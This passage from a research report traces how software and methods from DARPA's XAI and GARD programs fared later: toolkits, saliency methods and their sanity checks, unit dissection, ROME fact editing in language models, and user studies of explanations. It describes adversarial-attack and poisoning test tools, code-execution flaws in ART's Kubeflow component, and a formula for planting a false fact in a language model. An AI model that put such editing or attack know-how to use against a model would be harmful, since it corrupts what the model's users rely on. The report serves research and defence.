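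The package xaitk-saliency is the part that continued. It makes saliency maps by altering parts of an image and recording how the model's output changes. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) lists the five methods the package then contained, which explain models that classify images, detect objects, retrieve similar images or play games. The oldest method dates from 2014, three years before XAI began, so the package is only partly a product of the program.

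DARPA first funded another year of work to produce an initial version of the toolkit. The CDAO then brought it into its testing program, JATIC. In November 2024, Kitware announced a $2.2 million second-phase contract (Kitware, 2024). That is more than XAI's funding per team in fiscal 2019, but the contract also covers a second product, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which grew out of Kitware's work for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Kitware did not say how it would split the money between the two.

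The award was for one year, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024), but release 0.14.2 came out fifteen months after the announcement. Either the contract ran longer than planned or someone else paid for the last few months. Kitware also wrote that the new phase would support efforts to move the tools into "more operational environments" and increase their use across the department. So in late 2024, three years after XAI ended, Kitware was still seeking users inside the Pentagon for the program's best-funded software.

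XAI was meant for analysts and operators, but by then the intended users had changed. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their main users were data scientists, researchers and machine-learning practitioners. Kitware's current guide, *Getting Started with xaitk-saliency*, is for people who test models, possibly without access to their internals.

In one of the 2023 examples, Hu and colleagues compared two detectors trained on the same drone photographs, with similar accuracy scores of 30.8 and 25.9. The saliency maps suggested that one detector picked out pedestrians by their heads and feet and the other by their torsos. That could help a tester choose a detector for a place where walls or vehicles hide people's legs.

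Kitware saw an opportunity in testing early. In 2021 the saliency package was already a "centerpiece" of Kitware's talks with the Joint AI Center, a Pentagon office that later became part of the CDAO.

The rest of the collection has no comparable record. In April 2024 the XAITK website still offered "a searchable repository of independent contributions", each under a license chosen by its contributor. This arrangement was easy to set up, but it left each team responsible for its own code. By November 2024 Kitware described XAITK as just a platform for visual saliency algorithms, with a focus on computer vision. Neither of its announcements that month mentions work on the causal narratives, dialogues and teaching examples that other XAI teams had built, though some teams may have kept their own code running. The 2023 package covered the autonomy half of XAI with one method for game-playing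 agents.

Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* still lists XAITK in 2026, but the company is developing a separate toolkit, MAGNET, to evaluate generative AI.

### Two Six replaced Armory before GARD ended

In 2023, while GARD was still running, Two Six Technologies copied all of Armory's code to start a version for JATIC. Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy*, written for JATIC's leaders that year, explains that the copy stayed on a closed server at first because the CDAO had not settled how the program should handle open-source software. The two versions soon diverged "radically", as the company had expected. The company planned to publish the new version by the end of the year as the next Armory, called armory-library.

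GARD's researchers kept using the original until their program ended, while a notice on it told everyone else to use the successor. The original's last release, 0.19.2, fixed a single error in the data-poisoning tests, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*. Nobody changed the code after January 19, 2024. This handover was better planned than XAI's because the next sponsor was already paying for development before DARPA stopped.

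However, the successor lacks some of the features DARPA paid for in the retired original. According to its description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, it specializes in attacks on finished models, with data poisoning planned for "future releases". The original could test defenses against poisoning, one of GARD's main subjects. It also came with a ready-made setup for a speech-recognition model, whereas the successor's description names only image classification and object detection as examples of what it can test.

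Two Six had promised other JATIC contractors a release every quarter. piwheels' *armory-library* lists twelve releases between August 2023 and June 26, 2024. The June 2024 release was still the newest around May 1, 2026, according to DepScope's *armory-library*. Developers kept changing the code for at least a year after that release, with 73 commits in the twelve months to July 2025, but people who installed the package in the usual way didn't get these changes.

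Three people made the 73 commits, and none of them had contributed to the original repository. David Slater, the most active programmer on the original, has 458 commits in both repositories because the successor copied the old history and he added nothing afterwards. The successor's total of 2,985 commits overstates the new work because it includes more than a thousand commits from the GARD era. Two Six kept the product and the contract but largely changed the programmers.

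Few outsiders seem to use the successor. It had 61 downloads in a month, according to a count dated August 31, 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* lists 227 monthly downloads for the original at about the same time, a year and a half after Two Six retired it. By July 2025, five people had filed all 117 reports in the successor's public issue tracker, where users normally post bugs and requests, and at least four of them worked on the code.

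The public issue tracker doesn't show how much the military uses Armory, because Two Six set up its servers so that issues raised inside JATIC would stay private.

### ART had an owner before GARD

IBM released ART in 2018, the year before DARPA called for GARD proposals. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* explains that version 1.0 went beyond images and deep learning to cover tabular data, which business customers often have. GARD's targets covered images, sound and video, so DARPA was helping to fund a product that IBM was already developing for other users.

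In June 2020 ART moved to LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source AI software. The foundation promoted ART to its highest tier in December 2021 because of its adoption, open governance and contributions from several organizations. Contributors and adopters included Two Six, MITRE, Intel, Microsoft and General Motors. Microsoft had built its security-testing tool, Counterfit, on libraries like ART. The foundation helped with program management, events, legal questions and marketing, but did not list paid programmers among its services. Beat Buesser, an IBM researcher, still led development.

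The arrangement worked well for years. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists 67 releases, about one every five weeks on average. It also lists about 6,000 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site GitHub), up from 2,800 at the end of 2021. The releases continued for more than a year after GARD's last big handover in early 2024.

Version 1.20.1 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), released on July 7, 2025, was still the latest on June 20, 2026, a gap about nine times as long as the average between earlier releases. A directory entry, *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, dates the last code change to December 12, 2025. It lists only thirteen open issues, so someone was probably still handling problem reports until then. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* shows no later change as of June 9, 2026. ART's documentation still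 described the library that month as "under continuous development".

The pause became more serious on May 12, 2026, when three security flaws in ART became public. All three affect versions up to 1.20.1 and are in a component for running ART inside Kubeflow, a system for automating machine-learning work on clusters of computers. In two of them, the component takes text that a user supplies as a setting, such as the name of a loss function, and runs it as program code, so an attacker who can edit the setting can run any code on the machine.

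The third flaw is in how the component loads a saved model. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the file format can contain Python code as well as the model's numbers, and that ART does not turn on the setting that would block this code. An attacker who puts a malicious file where the pipeline looks for models can take over the computer that is testing them. This matters because ART's users have good reason to load models they don't trust. People who use ART only as a library and never run the Kubeflow component should not be exposed.

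All three flaws have a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The software company Red Hat tracks them and last updated its entry on the file-loading flaw, *Bug 2476638 (CVE-2026-31229)* (2026), on July 8, 2026. Eight weeks after disclosure, the entry still had the status "NEW" and listed no fixed version. Red Hat's entries on the other two flaws, *CVE-2026-31228* (2026) and *CVE-2026-31230* (2026), listed no fixed version either. Red Hat's entries can lag behind a repair, but users who needed a safe version of the component that summer had no release to install.

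HEART, short for Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, did better over the same period. It packages a selection of ART's attacks for military testers and fits them to MAITE, common rules that let JATIC's tools exchange models and data. According to HEART-library's *Introduction to HEART*, testers can choose attacks by whether they would work on physical objects, what kind of change they make to the input, and how much the attacker knows about the model. DARPA drew similar distinctions in its call for GARD. Safety CLI's *heart-library* records additions such as adversarial patch attacks and a standard accuracy measure for object detectors.

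IBM published version 0.7.0 of HEART, a subset of ART, in October 2025, three months after ART's last release. The CDAO was paying for HEART, which probably explains why it had the more recent release. HEART relies on ART for its algorithms, so a long halt in ART's development would eventually become a problem for HEART too.

### What a download count measures

ART has about seventeen times as many downloads as xaitk-saliency and several hundred times as many as Armory's successor. The order of popularity is probably right, but the ratios mean very little as a measure of how much more popular ART is.

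ART's figure of 27,716 downloads includes automated traffic, and pepy.tech labels it that way. Many software teams have a server that rebuilds and retests their product after every change, often installing each package afresh. A team that did this fifty times a day would add 1,500 downloads a month to ART's total, close to the monthly total for xaitk-saliency, without any new person using ART.

Some packages are downloaded only because other software requires them. Armory's successor runs its attacks through ART, and a dependency list from its early days requires exactly ART 1.15.1, so installing the successor with that list also installs an old version of ART. About 37 percent of ART's downloads in the spring of 2026 were of versions older than 1.20.1. Projects that set their required versions years ago and never updated them could account for many of these downloads. They could also explain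 why people or automated systems still download the original Armory.

Download counts, on the other hand, understate use on closed networks. A military laboratory may download a package once, inspect it, and copy it to a network with no internet connection, where two hundred people can then install it, but the public index records only one download. Because JATIC exists to supply such users, low figures for HEART, xaitk-saliency and armory-library are to be expected whether the program is going well or nobody uses the tools. Only the CDAO's internal records could show which is the case.

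The download counts also come from different sources. HEART's count covers conda, one of two common channels for Python packages, while the others cover PyPI, the main index. The companion package that connects XAITK to JATIC's other tools, *xaitk-jatic*, had zero downloads on Anaconda after an update in January 2026, but its page there also had no installation commands. Release dates are a better guide to maintenance than download counts because a person has to decide to publish a new version.

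### Sponsors, owners and users

The stricter test requires paid maintenance. The saliency package meets it until at least February 2026, and HEART meets it until October 2025. Armory's successor probably meets it until July 2025, since three programmers are unlikely to have made 73 commits to a little-used testing library in their spare time. The original Armory does not meet it. ART clearly met it until its last release, but its status after December 2025 is doubtful.

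A new sponsor is the explanation that best fits this pattern. Each tool with a CDAO contract received paid work when its DARPA program had ended or was about to end, and the two newest releases in the table are from this group. The contract numbers in the acknowledgments of XAITK, Armory and HEART-library end in the digits 2032, 2035 and 2037 and otherwise match, except that XAITK's is missing its first letter. They look like awards from a single round in fiscal 2023. Sponsorship doesn't explain everything, though, because Kitware and Two Six had the same sponsor and started at about the same time, yet Kitware was still publishing releases in 2026 and Two Six stopped after June 2024. One possible reason is that HEART and armory-library both run ART's attacks for testers, and the CDAO may not have needed two such tools.

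Having an owner that predates the program seems to matter more for whether a tool is used than for whether it is maintained. ART was backed by a company, aimed at business customers and already released before GARD researchers contributed to it. XAITK faced more competition, because programmers who wanted saliency maps in 2021 could already get them from other tools. Hu and colleagues name several earlier explanation toolkits, including IBM's AIX360 and Captum. Armory's successor lists both Captum and xaitk-saliency among its dependencies.

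Outside users did surprisingly little to maintain the code. ART has far more outside users than the other tools, including some at large companies with their own security staff, and its license allows anyone to fix a copy. A few may well have done so privately, but by early July 2026 no one had publicly released a version without the three flaws. ART came closest to having the self-sustaining community that Draper had hoped for, but its releases still seem to have depended on a small group at IBM.

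Four tools are too few to tell which of these explanations is right, especially since three share a sponsor and IBM made two. HEART, xaitk-saliency and Armory's successor would all lose their known source of money if the CDAO stopped paying for JATIC. Only ART has shown that it can attract many users outside the Pentagon.

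## Explanation methods in later research papers

Researchers can keep using a method after its original software falls out of use, because they can rewrite the code from the paper. Citations show which later researchers knew of a method, and a paper's funding acknowledgement names the grants or contracts that paid for the work. Both are rough guides, since people cite papers they have barely used, and acknowledgements that list several sponsors seldom give each one's share.

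RISE, a method from the XAI years, makes saliency maps, and researchers still use it for much the same purpose. Network Dissection, from the same period, labels the inner parts of image networks. Some of its inventors later did related work on language models.

### How RISE works

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, described a way to identify, without looking inside a model, which parts of a picture it relies on. They worked at Boston University, which was part of Berkeley's XAI team, and acknowledged partial support from the XAI program.

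The method covers random parts of the picture, runs the model on what is left, and records its score for one class. After thousands of random masks, a pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that left it visible. Suppose the class is "goldfish" and three masks produce scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. A pixel visible only in the first two gets (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. A pixel visible only in the last two gets (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45. With so few masks, a patch of background could score well just because it was visible at the same time as the fish, so the method needs thousands.

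For an image *I*, a model score *f* and *N* random masks *M*, the estimate for pixel *p* is

*S*(*p*) ≈ Σ *f*(*I* ⊙ *Mᵢ*) · *Mᵢ*(*p*) / (*N* · E[*M*])

Here *Mᵢ*(*p*) is 1 if mask *i* leaves pixel *p* visible and 0 if it hides the pixel, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and E[*M*] is the chance that a pixel is visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes many such methods in common terms, shows that with all-or-nothing masks the formula gives the model's mean prediction when the pixel is included.

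Petsiuk and his co-authors used masks with soft edges. They drew each mask on a 7 by 7 grid, left each cell visible with a probability of one half, smoothly enlarged the grid to 224 by 224 pixels and shifted it at random. Hiding pixels independently would have created speckled images that can distort a model's score.

One of their maps showed why a standard classifier detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The model had recognized the white sheep but classified the black one as a cow, perhaps because its training data contained few black sheep.

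The RISE paper compared its method with others by removing pixels from an image, starting with those each method rated most important, and plotting the model's score as it fell. A good importance map makes the score drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under this "deletion" curve is better. On one network RISE scored 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME, the 2016 method that DARPA's call had cited, and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals. An "insertion" test, which adds pixels back to a blurred picture, ranked the three methods in the same order.

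These scores are somewhat biased toward RISE, because the method and the test both work by hiding pixels and watching the output. An older method called CAM did slightly better on the same network when the test was whether a map's brightest point fell inside a box that a person drew around the object. RISE was also slow, needing 4,000 to 8,000 runs of the model per picture, and some of its maps were noisy.

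RISE defended leaving people out of the evaluation. A model might recognize a car partly by the road under it, and a comparison with human-drawn boxes would penalize a saliency map that correctly showed this. But XAI's goal was to help analysts, and a map can accurately reflect the model without helping them. Deletion and insertion scores also cost far less than an experiment with users, so later researchers had good reason to adopt them.

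### From classifiers to object detectors

RISE needs a single score to average, but an object detector produces many boxes, each with a position and a set of class probabilities. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) solved this with a version called D-RISE. For each masked picture, it finds the proposed box most similar to the one being explained and uses the similarity as the score.

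The similarity is the product of up to three numbers: how much the two boxes overlap, how closely their class probabilities agree, and the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. If these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the score is 0.36. Multiplying them gives a low score to a box with either the wrong location or the wrong label.

The maps showed that detectors used evidence from outside the boxes they drew, such as ski poles to find skis or a tap to find a sink. D-RISE can also explain an object that the detector missed, because a person can supply the box. With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took 70 seconds per picture on one detector and 170 on another, which is too slow for live video.

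Petsiuk did the work as an intern at Adobe, where several co-authors were employees. DARPA's XAI program partly supported it, according to the paper.

Later researchers applied RISE and D-RISE to new fields. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) used D-RISE on a medical detector. In one case, the detector marked two nodules where only one existed, and of the methods compared, only D-RISE could explain the correct and mistaken boxes separately. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) compared RISE and D-RISE with two other methods for industrial use. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) still described RISE seven years after it was published. According to Hu and colleagues, Kitware's saliency package includes both methods.

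### Tests that put saliency maps in doubt

Four months after RISE appeared, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which questioned whether some popular saliency maps depended on the model at all. They did the work at Google Brain and named no outside grant.

An edge detector is a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture. It uses no trained model, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps. A person who sees a bird's outline light up in such a map may conclude that the network recognized the bird, even if the map would have looked the same for any network.

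They proposed two tests:

- In the model test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after.
- In the data test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorize the nonsense, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

A map that hardly changes in the model test can't help anyone debug the model, and a map that hardly changes in the data test can't explain what the model learned. For example, if a map of a CT scan stays the same after someone has assigned the diagnoses at random, it can't explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

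Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant of plain gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Two other methods gave mixed results. After randomization, the bird was still visible in their maps, but the signs that separate evidence for a class from evidence against it were meaningless.

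Adebayo and his co-authors used a one-layer network to explain the outlines. In a uniform patch of sky, the same units switch on at every point, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the active units change and the gradient changes with them, so the edge appears in the map even if the network is untrained.

The 2018 tests did not include RISE. Its maps depend entirely on the model's outputs, so randomizing the model should destroy them. Petsiuk and his co-authors ran the model-randomization test on D-RISE in 2020 and got unintelligible maps, as expected. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) traces researchers' doubts about the reliability of saliency methods to the 2018 tests.

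### Doubts about the tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of pictures had distorted the results. In a standard set of handwritten digits, each picture contains only a digit. A correct map highlights the digit, and a map of an untrained network may well do the same, so the similarity doesn't prove that the method ignores the model.

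Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right answer was known and an untrained network would be unlikely to find it. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object and gave a different map for an untrained network. They accepted that a useful map must depend on the model, but concluded that comparing maps from trained and untrained networks might be too weak a test to separate good methods from bad ones.

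Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a flaw in the scoring. The tests use a standard measure of similarity between images, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps (how far they vary together), σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of pure random noise have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that draws noise therefore gets an excellent score. Plain gradients are naturally noisy, which may explain part of their success in 2018.

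Binder and his co-authors also showed that a faithful map should stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, randomizing the upper layers can't make the lake affect the output. Many modern networks also have shortcuts that carry signals past the randomized layer, and in one such network the outputs before and after randomization stayed strongly correlated. When the team tested methods by covering parts of the picture instead of randomizing layers, Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. Norwegian, Korean, German and EU sources funded this work.

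Neither reply gives a reason to trust maps that merely look convincing. Together they support using the model test as a minimum requirement, but not to rank methods. Researchers still run the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer kind of image network. The maps in XAITK belong to the family that does well on it, but a tester who uses them still has to consider that a half-covered picture is unlike anything in the model's training data and may get a strange score for that reason alone.

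### Labeling the parts of a network

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examines whether single units inside an image network stand for things that people have words for. A unit here is one channel of a layer, and it produces a coarse map of where in the picture it is active.

The researchers, at MIT, assembled a collection of images in which people had labeled the pixels with objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. They ran each image through a network, kept the places where a unit was in the top half percent of its activity, and compared this region with each label:

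*Match* = area of overlap / area covered by either one

If a unit's active region covers 100 pixels, a lamp covers 80, and 60 pixels are in both, the combined area is 120 pixels and the match is 60/120, or 0.5. Real matches were usually much lower, and the team counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the match was above 0.04. Human raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels in the top layer, compared with 91 percent of labels that people wrote. They accepted only 37 percent of the automatic labels in the first layer. The method also can't find a concept that is missing from the labeled images.

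One experiment tested whether single units mattered. The team mixed a layer's units by a random rotation, which preserves all the layer's information, and found 80 percent fewer distinct concepts. The original units therefore had some special relation to human concepts, at least in these networks.

Network Dissection often appears in accounts of XAI's results, but the program did not fund the original paper, which came out in April 2017, a month before XAI's research began. The paper's acknowledgement names the National Science Foundation, a Defense Department fellowship paid through the Navy, and several companies.

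DARPA funding began with the next step, *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which applied the method to generative adversarial networks (GANs). These networks produce pictures instead of classifying them. A unit that is active wherever a tree appears may be causing the tree or just accompanying it. To tell which, the team switched groups of units off by setting them to zero, or on by setting them to a fixed high value. They measured a group's causal effect on trees as the average amount of tree in the pictures with its units on, minus the average amount with them off.

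In a network that generated images of conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. Switching off the units for tables and chairs shrank those objects but did not remove them, perhaps because every conference room in the training images had them. Switching on "door" units over a building added a door in a matching style, but switching them on in the sky had no effect.

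The method could also repair a network. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 units that caused distortions. Switching them off lowered a standard measure of unrealistic output from 43.2 to 27.1, while switching off 20 random units left it unchanged. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map provides, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change and then tested the prediction.

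DARPA's XAI program, the National Science Foundation and the joint MIT-IBM lab all supported GAN Dissection, *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). Other groups then took up the subject without American funding. *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations* (2024), for example, cites GAN Dissection and had German public funding.

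### Finding and changing a fact in a language model

Explanation methods moved from images to language through an editing technique. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau and others treated one layer of an image generator as an associative memory, a table in which one pattern (the key) retrieves another (the value). A user could then edit one entry to change a rule the network followed.

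Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied this idea to language models. They first had to find out where a model keeps a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and did so by running the model three times:

1. They ran it normally and saved all its internal activity.
2. They added noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer.
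3. They repeated the noisy run but restored the saved activity at one point in one layer, and measured how far "Seattle" recovered.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single location, in layer 15 at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those percentage points. The effect came mostly from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each word separately, and much less from attention, which moves information between words.

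To test this, they edited the layer. If *W* is its table of weights, *k* the key for "Space Needle" and *v* a value that makes the model answer "Paris", the new table has to return *v* for *k* and disturb everything else as little as possible. The solution is

*W*_new = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

where *C* describes which keys usually occur together. Multiplying *W*_new by *k* gives exactly *v*. The 2020 work on images had needed a gradual search to solve the same problem, while the simpler layers of a language model allowed a direct formula. The method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing.

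After ROME edited a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the model rated the false fact as more likely than the true one in all direct prompts and in 96 percent of paraphrases. On related subjects that should not have changed, it rated the right answer as more likely 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before the edit. Ordinary retraining on the new fact reduced this to 40 percent. ROME changed only one fact at a time and in one direction, so editing the Space Needle's location did not update the model's answer about which landmark the city has.

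Meng and Bau's work was funded by DARPA's XAI program, by SAIL-ON, a DARPA program on AI in unfamiliar situations, and by an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker. An Israeli co-author had Israeli grants. In the paper, they thank Bill Ferguson, among others, for discussions and financial support. William Ferguson led Raytheon BBN's XAI team, and the XAI contract number is the same as in the 2020 paper on individual units, so the XAI money probably reached the researchers through Raytheon's team.

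*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model, appeared in February 2022, after XAI had ended. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model with a different internal design from GPT's.

Bau had moved to Northeastern University, where he leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service that lets researchers examine and alter the internals of large open models they couldn't run themselves. The National Science Foundation awarded it $9 million in 2024. The table shows the funding for this line of work.

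| Work | Year | Subject | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 2017 | Labels for units in image classifiers | National Science Foundation (NSF), Defense Department fellowship, companies |
| GAN Dissection | 2018 | Units that cause objects in generated pictures | MIT-IBM lab, DARPA XAI, NSF |
| *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* | 2019 | What image generators leave out | MIT-IBM lab, DARPA XAI, NSF, Hong Kong |
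| *Understanding the Role of Individual Units* | 2020 | Units in classifiers and generators | MIT-IBM lab, DARPA XAI, NSF, Spain, Hong Kong |
| ROME | 2022 | Facts in language models | Open Philanthropy, DARPA XAI and SAIL-ON, Israeli funders |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | 2024 | Shared access to the internals of large models | NSF |

### Interpretability with other money

Other researchers, funded by the companies they worked for, were studying the internals of networks at the same time. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google published work on visualizing what units respond to. In 2020, Olah's group, by then at OpenAI, described "circuits", small sets of connected units that carry out a recognizable step. Olah later co-founded Anthropic, whose researchers extended the idea to language models.

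Language researchers also had their own methods. The three-run experiment in ROME extends a 2020 study of gender bias in language models by Jesse Vig, Yonatan Belinkov and others. Belinkov also co-authored ROME. A 2021 study by Mor Geva and others proposed that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories. ROME cites both studies, as well as Anthropic's 2021 work on how attention copies information.

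By 2023 much of the effort had moved from single neurons to features. A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a layer's activity into a larger number of components, called features, ideally with one meaning each. Researchers still have to find out what each feature means, so the problem Network Dissection addressed remains open, and it now applies to a much wider range of units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) sets out a common framework, including sanity checks, for judging explanations of neurons, image channels and autoencoder features.

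The broader ambition of explaining a whole network has lost ground. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus away from it.

### How much came from XAI

The evidence that a later paper grew out of the XAI program is strongest for ROME. A DARPA XAI contract paid for part of it, one of its lead authors had developed Network Dissection, and its editing formula comes from his work on image generators. XAI money also supported the group while it changed research topics, which a grant tied to image networks might not have done.

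The field as a whole is much more likely to have had separate origins. Olah's group, the language researchers and the developers of sparse autoencoders had other employers and sponsors, and ROME drew on their work at least as much as it contributed to it. Researchers now treat these lines of work as one literature. For example, *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), on a brain-inspired kind of network, cites the 2020 paper on units, Olah's circuits work and ROME together. These citations show which work the researchers considered relevant, but they don't establish that one work led to another.

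Even the dissection research might have continued without DARPA. It began before XAI, and the MIT-IBM lab and the National Science Foundation also funded it from 2018. XAI may have sped up or expanded the work, but the acknowledgements don't list funding amounts.

The purpose of the research also changed. Papers that followed RISE still tried to explain a model's output to people, but mostly evaluated the explanations without users. The dissection group moved from human-readable labels to experiments on where a network stores information. In ROME, 15 volunteers judged whether the edited model's text was fluent and consistent, but the study did not test whether knowing where a fact was stored helped people decide when to trust the model. Part of XAI's explainability budget had therefore gone to interpretability, which later sponsors were more willing to fund.

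## User experiments: whether explanations help people

Gunning and Aha described XAI's aim as AI that end users could understand and appropriately trust. The direct test is to give people explanations and see whether they make better decisions.

### What the experiments measure

As in XAI's evaluation template, a typical experiment randomly assigns people to do the same task using an AI with or without explanations. Many also include a group that works without any AI. Comparing that group with people who receive explanations doesn't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the AI's advice.

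Researchers then measure one or more of these:

- Prediction: whether participants can say what the system will do next, which tests their understanding of it.
- Task accuracy: how often their final decisions are right.
- Reliance: how often they follow the AI when it is right, and how often they follow it when it is wrong.

Explanations can increase the number of correct decisions users make while making them worse at catching the AI's errors, so measuring accuracy alone can hide a problem. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, users accept 70 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, and make 56 + 10 = 66 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 90 percent of the right answers and 80 percent of the wrong ones, and the total rises to 72 + 4 = 76, but they catch only 4 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 10. If the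 AI were right only half the time, the same change in behavior would lower the number of correct decisions from 60 to 55.

### XAI's own studies

XAI's researchers ran user studies with about 12,700 participants, according to the retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). A researcher guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 took part on their own, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The program held one major round of evaluation in its first phase and two in its second.

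For the final year, Vorm's evaluation team at the Naval Research Laboratory developed an "explanation scoring system". It rated the design of user studies rather than the explanations themselves, covering the choice of task, users and hypothesis, the interface, the data collection and the analysis. This suited a program that had given up common test problems, since an evaluator can judge whether two experiments are sound even if their tasks differ. But a high score meant only that a team had tested its explanations properly. The retrospective gives no average effect across the studies, so the total of 12,700 participants shows how much effort went into testing but not whether the explanations helped.

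Oregon State's team, which worked on game-playing agents, had trouble finding an explanation that clearly worked. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), 124 people watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four areas the tank would attack, then saw what it did. One group got no explanation of the action, a second saw a saliency map of what the agent was attending to, a third saw bars showing the kinds of reward it expected, and a fourth saw both.

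At the end of the two-hour session, participants wrote descriptions of how the agent worked, which the researchers scored. Only participants who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw none. The bars helped participants predict the agent's next move more than the saliency map did, but every group did well on some decisions and badly on others. No group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions.

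The team suspected that the agent itself was part of the problem, because it had learned to act without learning how the game would respond. They built a new agent for a version of StarCraft II that planned by looking ahead. They showed explanations of this agent to 11 students, and explanations of an agent that couldn't look ahead to 11 others. The first group made 48 comments that used the explanations to discuss the agent's reasoning, and the second group made 20. This was encouraging, but counting comments doesn't show that the students understood the agent correctly.

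The team got its clearest result by changing what users did with the explanations. The US Army has used after-action reviews since the 1970s to help soldiers learn from an exercise. In the AI version, a person says what should happen next, watches what happens, explains why, and suggests what the agent should have done differently. Dodge and his co-authors asked experienced gamers with no background in AI to find flaws in the planning agent's reasoning. Those who followed the review filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for those who had the same explanations without the review.

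There were only ten known flaws, so some of the 13.2 reports must have been false alarms or repeats. Even so, people who followed the review found significantly more of the flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Both groups had explanations, so the experiment shows the value of the review routine, not of the explanations. It also suggests that XAI's teams could have gained more by teaching people to use an explanation than by redesigning it.

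Berkeley's team found that people trusted a system more when it could take their advice than when it only explained itself. Gunning and his co-authors called this "intriguing", but it is hard to interpret because XAI's goal was for users to trust a system as much as it deserved, which is sometimes very little. People may have trusted the system more because their advice corrected its mistakes, or because they liked having some control. Measuring how much people relied on the system when it was right and when it was wrong could distinguish these two possibilities.

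### Average effects in later experiments

By the mid-2020s, researchers had run enough experiments on people working with AI to combine the results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks and separated the effect of explanations from that of the AI's advice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the data Vaccaro's team had collected to test whether learning the right answer after each case made a difference.

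All three analyses use a standardized effect size, Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 10 points.

| Comparison | Analysis | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
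| People with AI, against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
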